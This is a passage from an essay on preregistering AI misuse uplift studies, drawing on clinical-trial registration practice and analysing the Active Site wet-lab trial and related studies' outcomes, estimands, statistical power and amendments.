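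Other journals thought checking was someone else's job. *JAMA* told the team that inaccurate registry entries were more a matter for the registries' managers. The *New England Journal* replied that any interested reader could compare the paper with the plan. But each comparison took the team between one and seven hours, and only 29 of the 67 trials had a public protocol from before the trial. One *Annals* trial had three different sets of planned outcomes from the same period, one in each of two registries and one in a protocol. Even the *New England Journal*'s editors made a mistake when they tried a comparison, taking a result from the fourth week of treatment for one from the fourth week after treatment.

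A registered plan makes undisclosed changes detectable, but someone still has to look for them. Editors got large numbers of researchers to register by refusing to publish unregistered trials, which worked because an editor can check for a registration number in seconds. Comparing every reported outcome with the plan takes hours and may start an argument with the authors. If AI developers register their uplift studies but don't give an auditor the time and access to make that comparison, undisclosed changes will probably go unnoticed, as they have in clinical trials.

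### Where the comparison with uplift studies fails

Uplift studies share many of the weaknesses of clinical trials, and a register would also reveal studies that a developer began and never reported. However, uplift researchers face few of the pressures that make medical researchers register.

The ICMJE policy applies to studies of how a health-related intervention affects a health outcome, so it doesn't cover uplift studies. Hong and colleagues registered their trial anyway, but a developer that publishes results on its own website doesn't need a journal's approval. It also doesn't need a regulator's approval to release a model in the United States. It can therefore change its primary outcome and release the model without first explaining the change to a regulator, whereas a drug company might have to explain such a change to the FDA before it could sell the drug.

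The medical deadlines are also far too long for uplift studies. Developers often plan to release a model so soon after training that, with 21 days to register, they could run the whole study and read the results before writing the plan. With a year to report results, the model might be off the market before they were due.

The biggest difference between clinical trials and AI misuse uplift studies is what the sponsor hopes to find. In medicine and psychology, researchers claim fewer positive results once they have to register, which is welcome where the main danger is a false claim of benefit. An AI developer usually prefers a null result, and a rise in null results could simply mean more weak studies. Registration may not do much to prevent weak studies. Toth and colleagues found that 72% of preregistered studies gave a reason for their sample size, compared with 29% of others, but the studies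 that gave a reason did not have larger samples.

A closer medical parallel is the non-inferiority trial, in which a company tries to show that a new treatment is not materially worse than an existing one. The sponsor benefits from finding little difference, as the developer does in an uplift study. The eCFR rules require the sponsor of such a trial to report its margin and power calculation, though only with the results. For an uplift study, outsiders would need both before the data are in. Otherwise, the developer could choose a margin just above whatever difference it found.

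Openness causes a further problem, because a good registry entry describes the outcome exactly, and in an uplift study that description may point to a difficult step in making a weapon. Medicine has some experience with secrecy, usually for commercial reasons. The American registry normally withholds entries for devices until they are approved, and the government can waive reporting of results on grounds of national security. When it grants a waiver, it must tell Congress why and mark the public record to show that something is missing. A developer filing a confidential plan could leave a similar dated mark on the public record without describing the task.

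## Fixing the participants, the comparison, the outcome and the analysis

A developer can register a plan, publicly or confidentially, and still leave most choices open if the wording is loose. For example, "Novices will attempt a laboratory task" rules out very little. The table gives a vague and a sufficient entry for each part of a plan. The entries describe a larger version of the invented study, in which people attempt a harmless stand-in task with or without a model.

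| Item | Vague entry | Sufficient entry |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Novices in biology | Adults with no biology degree and at most two weeks of laboratory work, who have used a chatbot weekly for six months |
| Model | A leading chatbot | One named version, frozen for the whole study, with web search on and refusals switched off |
| Comparison arm | Internet access | Search engines and online textbooks, on supplied laptops that block chatbots and AI summaries |
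| Task | A relevant laboratory task | The task in the appendix, alone, with six hours and two attempts |
| Primary outcome | Performance | An instrument reading above a stated value within the six hours |
| Scoring | Experts will grade the work | A technician who does not know the arms takes the reading |
| Dropouts | Handled appropriately | Everyone stays in the arm they started in, and anyone who leaves counts as a failure |
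| Test | Standard statistical tests | A one-sided z-test at the 5% level, with a 95% interval for the risk ratio |
| Other outcomes | Corrected where necessary | No correction for the primary outcome; Bonferroni across the four others |
| Sample size | As many as feasible | 130 in each arm, for 90% power if success rises from 15% to 30%; no analysis until everyone has finished |

Most of these entries take a sentence or two to write. Several of them settle questions on which researchers disagree.

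### Novices or experts

Studies use "novice" for quite different people. The pilot in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* recruited Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had never done laboratory biology. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, relied on self-reported backgrounds. Their participants included film and English graduates as well as Python programmers, and some had already evaluated language models. Someone good at prompting may get far more out of a model than someone who isn't, so the entry should cover skill with chatbots as well as experience in biology.

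A more basic objection is that novices are the wrong people to study, because the person to worry about may be a biologist who is stuck on one step. An expert knows what to ask and can spot a wrong answer, so experts will probably benefit from a new model before novices do. A developer that waits for novices to show uplift may raise the alarm long after the model has become useful to people with some training. Past attackers also had expertise. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had graduate-trained scientists, and the FBI concluded that a scientist at an American biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

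The usual reply is that there are far more novices. Suppose one person in a million would commit mass murder given the means. A country of 100 million people would contain about 100 of them, but its 100,000 trained biologists would include only 0.1 on average. A model that gives novices real ability therefore adds many more potential attackers than one that helps only experts, even if each novice is less likely to succeed. Some experts also already have much of the dangerous ability, so a model can add less to it.

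It is unclear whether novices or experts gain more from using a model. In OpenAI's GPT-4 study, the biologists improved more than the students, but the students had a version of the model that refused dangerous questions. Zhang and colleagues compared novices who had models with experts who did not, so they did not measure how much a model helps an expert. The novices scored higher on three of four benchmarks, but they also had more time on some questions. For example, they had up to 90 minutes per question on the virology test, while the experts had only 15 to 30.

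Experts vary so much that a small trial could easily put the better ones in one arm. A crossover design reduces this problem by comparing each expert with themselves. Each expert does one task with the model and a matched task without it, in random order. The tasks have to be equally hard, though, and what people learn in the first may help them in the second.

I think the two positions are easier to reconcile than they look, because they concern different warnings.

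If a framework defines its threshold by what novices can do, the study should test novices. A developer that wants an earlier warning can register a separate study of people with partial training, but it shouldn't choose between the two groups after seeing which one improved. Neither group will match real attackers, whom researchers cannot recruit. Seven of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees tried to assess help to an attacker, and such studies have to use students or professionals as stand-ins.

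### The model and what it is compared with

A product name does not identify the exact version of a model, because companies update models without renaming them. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a model began refusing many more requests while the team was preparing its study, and that the team could no longer access the earlier version. If an update reaches all participants at the same time, the comparison between the arms is still fair, but the result is for a product that changed during the study. The comparison is less reliable if only some participants get the update.

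The simplest way to keep the model from changing during a study is to freeze one version, which a developer testing its own model can usually do. Otherwise, the plan can specify what happens when a new version appears. Zhang and colleagues gave participants several models and added Claude Opus 4 when it came out halfway through the study. Only 11% of participants used it, and the researchers found no significant effect on the results.

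The entry should also state which safeguards are active. Testing with refusals switched off measures what the model could do for someone who got past them, while testing with refusals on measures the product that ordinary users get. Both are worth knowing, but a developer that doesn't specify this in advance could test the restricted version and present the result as a limit on the model's ability.

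Comparison arms also vary, with some studies allowing only basic internet search and others providing human experts or other software. Zhang and colleagues told the internet-only group to use a search tab without AI summaries. They logged all use of models on their own platform, but could not rule out use elsewhere. They considered cheating unlikely because most of the people doing written tasks worked on site for hourly pay, with no bonus for correct answers. These conditions probably reduced cheating, but they may also have reduced effort, whereas a real attacker would be highly motivated. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* suggests giving the comparison group the same interface with the AI features disabled, so that the benefit of a better screen layout is not mistaken for AI uplift.

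### How the outcome can decide the verdict

The study by Zhang and colleagues, a collaboration led by the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, shows how much the measured uplift depends on the choice of outcome. In the study, 57 novices worked on computer-based biology problems from eight benchmarks for up to 13 hours. The headline result was that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but results differed greatly between individual tasks.

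| Test | Mean score with models | Mean score with internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 27.7% | 5.1% | 5.4 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 10.4% | 4.0 |
| A coding task from ABC-Bench | 77.8% | 16.7% | 4.7 |
| Long-Form Virology | 53.4% | 58.2% | 0.9 |

A developer would have reported a fourfold gain if it had registered the Human Pathogen test as its primary outcome, but no uplift if it had registered Long-Form Virology, the longest task. The authors suspect that they found no uplift on Long-Form Virology because they gave everyone the key scientific paper, so participants had to interpret it but not find it. Only about 15 people took part in that task, too few to show that models made no difference.

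The headline figure is also an odds ratio, which is easy to mistake for a ratio of success rates. Odds are successes divided by failures. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, so people with models were right roughly three and a half times as often. The odds rose from 5/95 to about 17/83, or nearly fourfold. The two measures are similar here because success was rare. If accuracy had risen from 50% to 80%, the odds ratio would still have been 4, but people would have been right only 1.6 times as often. A plan that promises to report "the ratio" doesn't specify which of the two it means.

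None of these tasks required hands-on laboratory work. Scale AI notes in its summary that people would still have to turn the knowledge into action. Hong and colleagues had novices use models from the same generation in a real laboratory and found no significant difference in their primary outcome. The two results don't contradict each other, since the studies measured different abilities. But if a developer can wait for the results of both kinds of study before deciding which one tests its threshold, it can choose the conclusion it prefers.

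### Scoring without knowing the arm

Participants can see whether they have a chatbot, so researchers cannot blind them. People who expect the model to help may try harder or give up less easily. Researchers can blind the graders, but in a written test an experienced grader might immediately recognise the style of answers from people with models. Zhang and colleagues found that these answers were about 38 words longer on average and contained more step-by-step lists.

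As a precaution, researchers can ask graders to guess which arm each answer came from, and report how often the guesses are right. *Principles and Guidelines* also recommends a minimum level of agreement between graders, which researchers should set beforehand. Measuring the outcome with an instrument avoids most of these difficulties, though someone still has to choose the cut-off.

Automated scoring needs checking too. Zhang and colleagues used language models to label participants' comments, with the study arm hidden. The labels indicated that a model had refused a request from 25% of participants with models and 22% of those in the internet-only arm, who were not supposed to use one. Either the labelling was unreliable or some participants broke the rules. The same analysis produced the widely repeated finding that 89.6% of participants with models showed no sign of difficulty getting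 past safeguards, but that figure would include anyone who never mentioned a difficulty.

### What exactly is being estimated

Researchers also have to decide how to handle participants who give up. That decision is part of defining the **estimand**, the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate. In 2019 the International Council for Harmonisation, through which drug regulators and companies agree on common standards, adopted a guideline on defining estimands, ICH E9(R1). A full definition specifies the treatments, the population, the variable measured in each person, the summary that compares the groups, and the handling of "intercurrent events". These are events after treatment begins that change what the measurement means or prevent it from existing. In an uplift study they would include participants giving up, never opening the model, or secretly using a chatbot when assigned to the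 comparison arm.

The guideline describes five ways to handle such events. For a participant who stops using the model, researchers can:

- use the person's final result anyway (the "treatment policy" strategy);
- count the event itself as a failure ("composite");
- estimate what would have happened if the person had continued ("hypothetical");
- use the progress made up to that point ("while on treatment");
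- study only people who would have continued in either arm ("principal stratum").

Each strategy estimates a different quantity, and the estimates can differ a good deal. In the original invented study, 12 of 40 people succeeded with the model and 6 of 40 without it. Suppose that 4 people gave up in the model arm and 12 in the internet arm. If the researchers count them as failures, the ratio is still 2.0 and the p-value 0.054. If the researchers drop them, the success rates are 12/36 (33%) and 6/28 (21%), the ratio falls to 1.6, and the p-value rises to 0.15.

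Excluding dropouts from the analysis would be a mistake if the model kept people going, because persistence would then be part of the uplift. Excluding them can also make the evidence for a difference look stronger. In Hong and colleagues' trial, the p-value for one laboratory task was 0.059 when dropouts counted as failures and 0.025 when the analysis left out people who quit or missed too many sessions.

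A similar choice arises when people have the model but hardly use it. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends comparing everyone by the arm they were assigned to and then, as a check, estimating the effect on those who used the model. If 30 of the 40 people in the model arm used it, nobody in the other arm did, and access alone made no difference to the other 10, the effect on users is the overall difference of 15 percentage points divided by the share who used the model (0.75), which gives 20 percentage points.

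When some participants assigned to the model arm don't use the model, comparing everyone by assigned arm makes the danger look smaller. A serious attacker would presumably use it, so the plan should also include an estimate of the effect on participants who use the model, and specify which estimate the decision rule will use.

### A stricter level for new claims

Researchers can test secondary outcomes in a fixed order, each at the 5% level, and stop at the first non-significant result. This avoids the stricter thresholds of a Bonferroni correction and keeps the chance of any false positive at 5%, but a poor choice of order can leave an important outcome untested.

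*Principles and Guidelines* reserves its 0.005 significance level for new causal claims, because early studies set precedents in a young field where researchers have many ways to reach 0.05. It would allow a looser level for direct replications and for registered studies with more than 1,000 people per group. It also recommends that researchers report exact p-values and describe the evidence as "suggestive" or "strong", instead of dividing results into significant and non-significant.

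To detect a rise from 15% to 30% with 90% power, a one-sided test needs about 230 people in each arm at the stricter 0.005 level, compared with 130 at the 0.05 level. The median study that Paskov and colleagues discussed had 110 participants in total. With 55 in each arm, a study would have about 60% power to detect the same rise at the 0.05 level and 24% at 0.005.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 models, 100 raise the success rate from 15% to 30% and 900 have no effect. Each model gets its own study with 130 people in each arm.

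| Level | Dangerous models detected | Dangerous models missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 90 | 10 | 45 |
| 0.005 | 63 | 37 | 4 or 5 |

The stricter level raises the share of alarms that are real from 67% to 93%. It avoids about 40 false alarms but misses 27 more dangerous models. That may be a good trade for an academic paper claiming that AI helps novices. It looks like a bad one for a release decision, because a false alarm may lead to unnecessary safeguards or a repeat study, while a miss could put a dangerous model on the market without safeguards. A developer could reasonably require a p-value below 0.005 before announcing a new kind of uplift, but it should not treat a p-value of 0.02 as reassurance.

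The proposal partly allows for this. It recommends choosing a sample size suited to the stricter level, and considering a different kind of test when the aim is to show that an effect is small. *STREAM (ChemBio)* adds that reports should state clearly what a study does and does not have the power to show, especially when the sample is small. A developer that adopts the 0.005 level without enlarging its sample follows only the part of the advice that makes uplift harder to detect.

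### Looking at the results early

Researchers may be tempted to check the results while the study is still running. If they test at the 5% level after each fifth of the participants and stop at the first significant result, the chance of a false positive rises from 5% to about 14%. This is lower than the 23% for five independent tests because each test includes all the earlier data.

Medical statisticians have standard ways to correct for this. With five looks, researchers can require a p-value below about 0.016 every time, which keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%. Or they can start with an extremely strict threshold and relax it to about 0.041 by the last look. Either way, they need to fix the number and timing of the looks, or a formula for dividing the 5% among them, before they start.

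These corrections guard against false alarms, but a developer that hopes for a null result could benefit from stopping early while the result is still non-significant. Suppose the model raises success from 15% to 30%, and the full study would have 130 people in each arm. The full study would miss the effect about 10% of the time, but the result halfway through would be non-significant about 34% of the time. A developer that could stop at that point, citing cost or a release date, would more than triple its chance of missing the uplift.

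Studies sometimes stop early for reasons unrelated to their results. Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting data on one benchmark because participants had found some of its questions online. The authors who collected the data received no results until collection had ended, which makes it harder to suspect that they stopped because the results suited them. A plan can list acceptable reasons of this kind. If someone must look at the results before the study ends, the plan can assign this to a person outside the developer, who reports only whether the study should continue.

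### Describing before testing

The Los Alamos team rejects many of these methods for uplift studies. It prefers description to formal testing because it thinks people differ too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and that success is too hard to measure. In its pilot, five people had ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five had the internet alone. Both groups attempted a harmless three-day procedure with bacteria, and an expert helped anyone who got stuck.

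The pilot offers some support for this view. In early trials with a version of ChatGPT that accepted video and speech, volunteers kept getting instructions from the model to press a red button that their equipment didn't have. That is useful to know, and a p-value would not have revealed it. With five people in each arm, a significance test could detect only a very large difference. For a one-sided Fisher's test to give a p-value below 0.05, one arm would need at least four more successes than the other.

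Even without a test, a description of the results can depend on the choice of outcome just as much as a test does. The team describes its results as consistent with uplift. On the first attempt, three people with ChatGPT completed the procedure, compared with one without it, an apparent threefold gain. A split at least that wide in ChatGPT's favour would occur by chance about 26% of the time. After two attempts, the count was four against three. The paper's methods define success as detecting the intended protein in the final sample, and by that measure its table shows three against two.

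Differences between people are also a reason to assign them at random and recruit more of them, which is hard and expensive but possible. The team itself favours larger studies. Its rule of thumb is that if an attacker has a 1% chance of giving up after each failure, the model arm should have about 100 people, so that the study can detect success that occurs about 1% of the time. But a group of 100 would contain no such success 37% of the time. Researchers would need about 300 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

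A team can register a descriptive study. *Principles and Guidelines* asks researchers to state in the abstract whether a study is exploratory, and a plan can state this too. It would list the stages of the task, what observers will record at each one, what counts as a mistake and when an expert may step in. Most of these entries would be easy to write, because the Los Alamos team already recommends objective measurements, stages that everyone attempts even after failing an earlier one, and clear rules for observers. The researchers could still report anything unexpected, such as the red button. The plan should also state that the study cannot show a model to be below a danger threshold, because a developer might otherwise cite the lack of a significant difference in a study of ten people as evidence of safety.

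## Keeping to the plan and amending it: the Active Site trial

In the summer of 2025, the research nonprofit Active Site ran an uplift trial in a physical laboratory. Hong and colleagues, who published the results in February 2026, call it the largest public trial of its kind. Between the first registration and the final analysis, the team made five changes to the tasks, the models or the statistics. Hong and colleagues disclose all five and give the timing of each, so readers can judge whether any of them could have favoured a particular result.

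### From registration to results

The team recruited 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of experience with the main laboratory techniques. Everyone took a four-hour course in using language models. The team then randomly assigned 77 people to an arm with models and the internet, and 76 to an arm with the internet alone. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions between 26 June and 22 August. They worked on a pipetting exercise, three "core" tasks (cell culture, cloning and a production step) and a measurement task, without being taught how to do them. The model arm could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous requests switched off.

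The primary outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Before participants began, the team registered the trial on AsPredicted, a website that stores dated study plans. The team registered the statistical analysis plan there separately, after the trial had started but before unblinding.

Between those two registrations, the researchers could see participants' overall performance, so it mattered greatly whether they could also tell the arms apart. Participants submitted samples under code names. Two couriers who knew the arm assignments collected the samples but took no part in scoring or analysis, and staff mixed samples from both arms before testing them. An independent statistician randomized participants using a method that outsiders can replay, and the study staff could not see the assignment list.

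The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI developers, provided part of the funding and had a representative on the trial's advisory board. The team consulted its funders about the design but gave them no authority over it.

### Five changes

| Change | When | What the team could know | Result it could favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| An easier pipetting standard let people move on to the core tasks | Day 2 | Early pipetting scores, without arms | No uplift, slightly |
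| The required yield in the cloning task fell to a fifth | Before anyone submitted a sample | Nothing about results on that task | Neither |
| The model arm received two new models | 7 and 18 August | Results so far, without arms | Uplift, slightly |
| The required yield in the production task fell to a fifth | After the last session, before unblinding | All results, without arms | Either, but only by luck |
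| Fisher's exact test replaced the z-test | Before unblinding | That successes were rare | No uplift |

Participants had to pass the pipetting exercise before starting the core tasks, and few did in the first days. The team therefore let participants move on if they met a lower standard or were still failing on day 10. By the end of the trial, 17 people in the internet arm and 14 in the model arm had never met the original standard. The model arm had also met it sooner, after a median of about two days compared with three. Keeping the original standard would have held back the internet arm a little more, so relaxing it removed a small advantage that the models might have given. But keeping it would also have excluded a fifth of the participants from the core tasks.

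The change to the cloning task corrected a mistake, since the kits that participants used could not produce the amount the plan asked for.

GPT-5 was available for the last 12 of the 39 sessions and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last five. Everyone in the model arm got them at the same time, and the paper defines the arm by company and model family, so the definition covers new releases. If the new models made any difference, they presumably helped the people who had them. However, the result describes a changing mixture of products. OpenAI's models produced about 42% of the text participants generated, Google's 33% and Anthropic's 26%, so none of the three companies could use the trial to clear a particular model.

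The production threshold deserves the most scrutiny because it directly affects the primary outcome and the team lowered it after collecting all the data. Hong and colleagues explain that they had supplied too little material for participants to reach the original level, and that they based the new one on what their own staff could achieve. Someone who wanted the change anyway could have found an equally good reason, so the change is credible mainly because the people who chose the new level did not know which samples came from which arm.

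There was also a good reason to switch from the z-test to Fisher's test. The z-test relies on an approximation that works badly when successes are rare, and only nine people in the trial completed all three core tasks. If seven of those nine had been in the model arm, the z-test would have given a p-value of 0.045 and Fisher's test 0.086. On the actual result, the z-test gives 0.64 and Fisher's test 0.76, so the choice of test did not affect the conclusion.

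The switch from the z-test to Fisher's test did make a difference for cell culture, a secondary outcome. In the model arm 53 of 77 people succeeded, compared with 42 of 76 in the internet arm. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.059, while the z-test, calculated as for the invented study, gives 0.042. Successes were common in this task, so the argument against the z-test did not apply, and with the original test the team could have reported a significant gain on one of the three core tasks. A developer hoping for a null result would have welcomed the switch, but the Active Site team made it without knowing which arm was ahead.

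### What a blinded change can still affect

If the team changes the success level while blinded, the change cannot produce apparent uplift except by chance. Suppose that the models made no difference. Each participant would then have produced the same yield in either arm, so the labels "model" and "internet" would be random with respect to the yields. Fisher's test would therefore produce a false positive no more than 5% of the time, whatever success level the team picked from the unlabelled results.

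Someone who sees the yields without knowing who was in which arm can still hide uplift by changing the success level. If only four of the 153 participants had succeeded, the p-value would have been 0.06 even with all four in the model arm. Raising the level until only four people are above it therefore guarantees a non-significant result. Setting it so low that almost everyone passes has the same effect.

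Active Site lowered a success threshold that few people were reaching, which adds successes and usually makes a difference easier to detect. A developer's plan for its own study could allow blinded changes to the threshold only if they bring the overall success rate closer to 50%, or it could leave such changes to someone outside the company. The plan could also require the developer to report the result at both the old and new thresholds, which adds one line to a table.

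### Fewer successes than anyone planned for

Four people in the model arm (5.2%) and five in the internet arm (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The one-sided p-value was 0.759, which is above 0.5 because the model arm did slightly worse.

The team had chosen its sample size after pilot simulations. It expected 18.8% of people to succeed without models and 40.4% with them. About 75 people in each arm would have given 90% power to detect that difference. The table compares those assumptions with the results.

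| Task | Planned, internet | Planned, models | Observed, internet | Observed, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 58% | 55% | 69% |
| Cloning | 58.5% | 85.5% | 18% | 16% |
| Production | 42% | 63% | 12% | 18% |
| All three | 18.8% | 40.4% | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Cloning and production were far harder for novices than the team had expected, and with so few successes the trial lost most of its statistical power. Hong and colleagues calculated that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. To detect a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2% with 90% power, the trial would have needed about 350 people in each arm. The result is compatible with models having any effect from cutting a novice's chance of finishing by three-quarters to more than doubling it. It is evidence against the very large effect the team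 had planned to detect, but much weaker evidence against a moderate one.

Researchers can plan for a wrong guess of this kind by registering a formula in advance that sets a new sample size partway through the trial, using the overall success rate across all arms combined. The combined rate does not show whether the model is helping, so it gives nobody a reason to stop early. Active Site could not do this because it had assigned all 153 people in a single batch and given them the laboratory for one summer. Hong and colleagues suggest larger pilot studies or more time for participants to finish.

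### Telling planned findings from later ones

Because the primary outcome held so little information, the researchers also fitted four statistical models to the results of all five tasks together and chose the one that best predicted data left out of the fitting. With it, they estimated that access to language models multiplied the success rate on a "typical" task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions are right, the true value has a 95% probability of lying in that interval. The estimated probability that language models helped at all was 85.5%. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

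These estimates are higher than 0.79 because the statistical model also uses the other tasks and the people who finished only some of them, and the model arm was ahead on four of the five tasks. Pooling is a sensible way to learn from a trial with nine complete successes. But the team chose it after seeing that completions were too few, and a different team might have pooled only the core tasks or weighted the tasks differently. Hong and colleagues call the analysis "post-hoc" in their abstract and report the three statistical models they rejected, which gave broadly similar pooled estimates.

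| Finding | When the team chose the analysis | Status |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks: 5.2% against 6.6%, p = 0.759 | Before the trial | Primary |
| Cell culture: 69% against 55%, p = 0.059 | Before unblinding | Secondary, one of four tests with no correction |
| Cell culture finished about six days sooner with models, p = 0.02 | Before unblinding | Planned, but labelled exploratory |
| No clear difference in benefit between kinds of participant | Before unblinding, except for use of models and YouTube | Exploratory |
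| A typical task: ratio 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) | Afterwards | Exploratory |

Without these labels, a developer could quote the ratio of 0.79, a critic could quote the ratio of 1.42, and readers could not tell which analysis the researchers had committed to.

Descriptions of the results do not always distinguish the planned analyses from the post-hoc ones. In its summary for general readers, Active Site gives the success rates of 5% and 7%, then a best estimate of the uplift between 0.69 and 2.4. It doesn't mention that this range comes from the post-hoc analysis. The interval for the registered comparison is wider, from 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues also slightly overstate their findings in the discussion, where they write that access to models did improve performance in cell culture. The speed result supports this, but the planned test of how many people succeeded did not reach significance.

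According to the summary, the model arm was also ahead at 16 of 17 steps in the core tasks. This is weaker evidence than a lead in 16 of 17 separate tests would be, because anyone who reaches the last step of a task has also passed the earlier ones. A few capable people in one arm can therefore put it ahead at almost every step. Counting steps is still useful when few people finish. A future trial could register the furthest step reached as an outcome, with a test that treats each participant as one observation.

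### Forecasts made before the results

Active Site also arranged for 77 people to predict, before the results were in, how many novices would complete all three core tasks. Thirty of them were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute conducted the survey, which Parry, Williams and colleagues describe in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

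| Median forecast | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (30) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists (17) | 30% | 40% |
| Everyone, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The recorded forecasts show that the result was not obvious beforehand. Most respondents expected clear uplift, and the virologists overestimated the novices most. The team was also optimistic. Its planning assumptions of 18.8% success without models and 40.4% with them were higher than the median forecasts, but both sets of figures implied that models would slightly more than double the success rate.

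The forecasters also estimated the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does a trillion dollars of damage. Their median was 0.3% before they saw the results and 0.2% after. Parry and colleagues write in their summary that most forecasters lowered their estimates, but only 26 of the 65 who answered the second survey did, while 30 made no change and nine raised theirs. The forecasters gave a median of 0.7% when asked to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% succeeded with models and 5% without.

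These answers help translate a trial result into risk before the next trial's findings are known, but they do not establish how much risk is too much. Hong and colleagues give no rule for crossing a threshold, and they note the lack of agreement on what counts as meaningful uplift for novices. A developer can learn from the trial that a fivefold uplift would roughly double the experts' estimate of the risk, but not whether the developer would then have to add safeguards.

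### Models that change faster than trials

An obvious objection to this much planning is that new AI models can come out before the results are published, as happened with the Active Site trial. Setting up the trial took four people more than a year. Luca Righetti, one of its two senior authors, writes in an essay for METR that AI companies launched four new frontier models while it was running. The paper appeared almost eight months after the first session, and by then a developer deciding about a new model could reply that the trial had tested old ones.

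Researchers who run such studies have the same worry. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, a later version of their interview study, describe a trade-off between speed and rigour, because a careful study of a long task can take months or years, and both the models and the question may have changed by the end. One interviewee described reviewers asking why a team hadn't tried some other model, as if researchers could rerun the study like a benchmark, when each run would need a new group of participants. Paskov and colleagues rate the challenges by how specific they are to language models, and give the highest rating only to the problem of models changing during a study.

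Later work suggests that the Active Site trial's result is out of date. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, presents an analysis by RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio of the participants' conversations with the models. The paper reports that the mid-2025 models often gave incorrect advice, and its chart shows that the 2026 models were more accurate. If the novices were held back partly by bad advice, newer models might help them more.

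This is a serious objection to relying on trials alone, but a weak one to registering them, because an unregistered trial would have become outdated just as quickly. Writing and registering a plan is a small part of a year's work, and most of it is making decisions the team has to make anyway. The objection does apply to a plan so rigid that researchers must either ignore a new model or abandon the registration, but amendments can deal with that.

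### Trials twice a year

Righetti accepts that a trial for every release is not feasible. He proposes a separate series of in-depth trials, perhaps two a year at first, each testing several models together. Developers would keep running benchmarks on every model, and the trials would show how far those benchmarks can be trusted. He compares the Active Site trial's cost of $1.9 million with the estimated costs of two leading biology benchmarks, $0.4 million and $2.9 million. Most of the trial's cost is fixed, so adding another model is fairly cheap. He considers skilled staff, especially people who can organise such a study, scarcer than money.

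Righetti's proposal depends on release decisions being at least partly reversible. If a later trial finds uplift, a company can tighten the safeguards on a model it runs on its own servers, but not on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and keep. He also excludes cases where the danger between trials would be intolerable or the wait too long.

Even with two trials a year, a model released just after one trial has begun might have to wait six months for the next. That trial would take another eight weeks, so about eight months would pass before any analysis. Whether this is acceptable depends on how likely misuse is in the meantime and how quickly the company can strengthen its safeguards. Righetti therefore wants companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows that they are needed, and to think beforehand about which results would require them.

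If developers rely on benchmarks between trials, they can again choose from a dozen and argue that the reassuring ones are the best guide to real uplift. In each trial's plan, researchers should therefore name the benchmarks they will compare with the trial's results and state the relation they expect. A developer could also take a fixed set of novices' questions from stored conversations, put them to each new model, and have experts grade the answers blind. Good answers would not prove that novices could carry them out, but a large improvement would be a reason to run the next trial sooner.

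### A standing protocol

Righetti mentions in a footnote that a trial could be "continuous", with new participants joining as new models appear. Medical researchers already run similar trials, called platform trials, in which treatments enter and leave under one master protocol. Britain's RECOVERY trial tested many COVID-19 treatments this way.

For uplift studies, the standing protocol would contain everything that does not depend on the model: who can take part, the task, the outcome, the scoring, the statistical test and the rule for reaching a verdict. Each new model would then need only a short entry with its exact version, its settings, which safeguards are active and the date participants will start using it. A developer could file that entry within a day of finishing the model, before any participant used it.

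Several models can share one internet-only arm. With 130 people in each arm, two separate studies need 520 people, while one study with two model arms and a shared internet-only arm needs 390. The protocol should compare each model only with internet-only participants who joined over the same period. Search engines change and people get better at using AI, so comparing this year's model arm with last year's internet-only arm would mix the model's effect with the effects of those changes.

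Testing many models, like testing many outcomes, makes a false positive more likely. With ten harmless models and independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is about 40%. Keeping the 5% level for every model is defensible because each release is a separate decision, but the protocol should fix this choice before the first model is tested. Otherwise, a developer could argue for a stricter correction after its own model fails.

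A standing protocol saves design time, but participants still need time to do the task. If a laboratory starts ten new people in each arm every week, it takes 13 weeks to recruit 130 per arm. With an eight-week task, the last of them finish about five months after the model enters the trial. Like the half-yearly trials, a continuous trial would usually produce results only after release, which is a weakness for models that a developer cannot withdraw.

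Some things will still change during the study, so the protocol needs a procedure for amending them. A public change log is a start. The history of one economics study on the AEA RCT Registry (2025), run by the American Economic Association, shows that its authors replaced their analysis plan between 30 July and 11 September 2025. It lists both files with their digital fingerprints, strings of characters computed from a file that make later alterations detectable. It does not include the reason for the change or what the authors had seen when they made it, and an uplift study's log must include both.

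An adequate amendment to the invented study might read as follows:

- **Change:** Participants who start after 20 May use version B of the model instead of version A.
- **Reason:** The provider is withdrawing version A.
- **Data seen:** 61 of 260 participants have finished. Nobody who took part in this decision has seen results by arm.
- **Effect on the analysis:** The main comparison includes everyone. A second comparison includes only people who started after 20 May.

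The Active Site paper contains most of this information for its five changes, and the ethics board that approved the protocol amendments should have its own dated record. Filing each amendment with the registry when it is made would let readers confirm the dates without relying on the authors.

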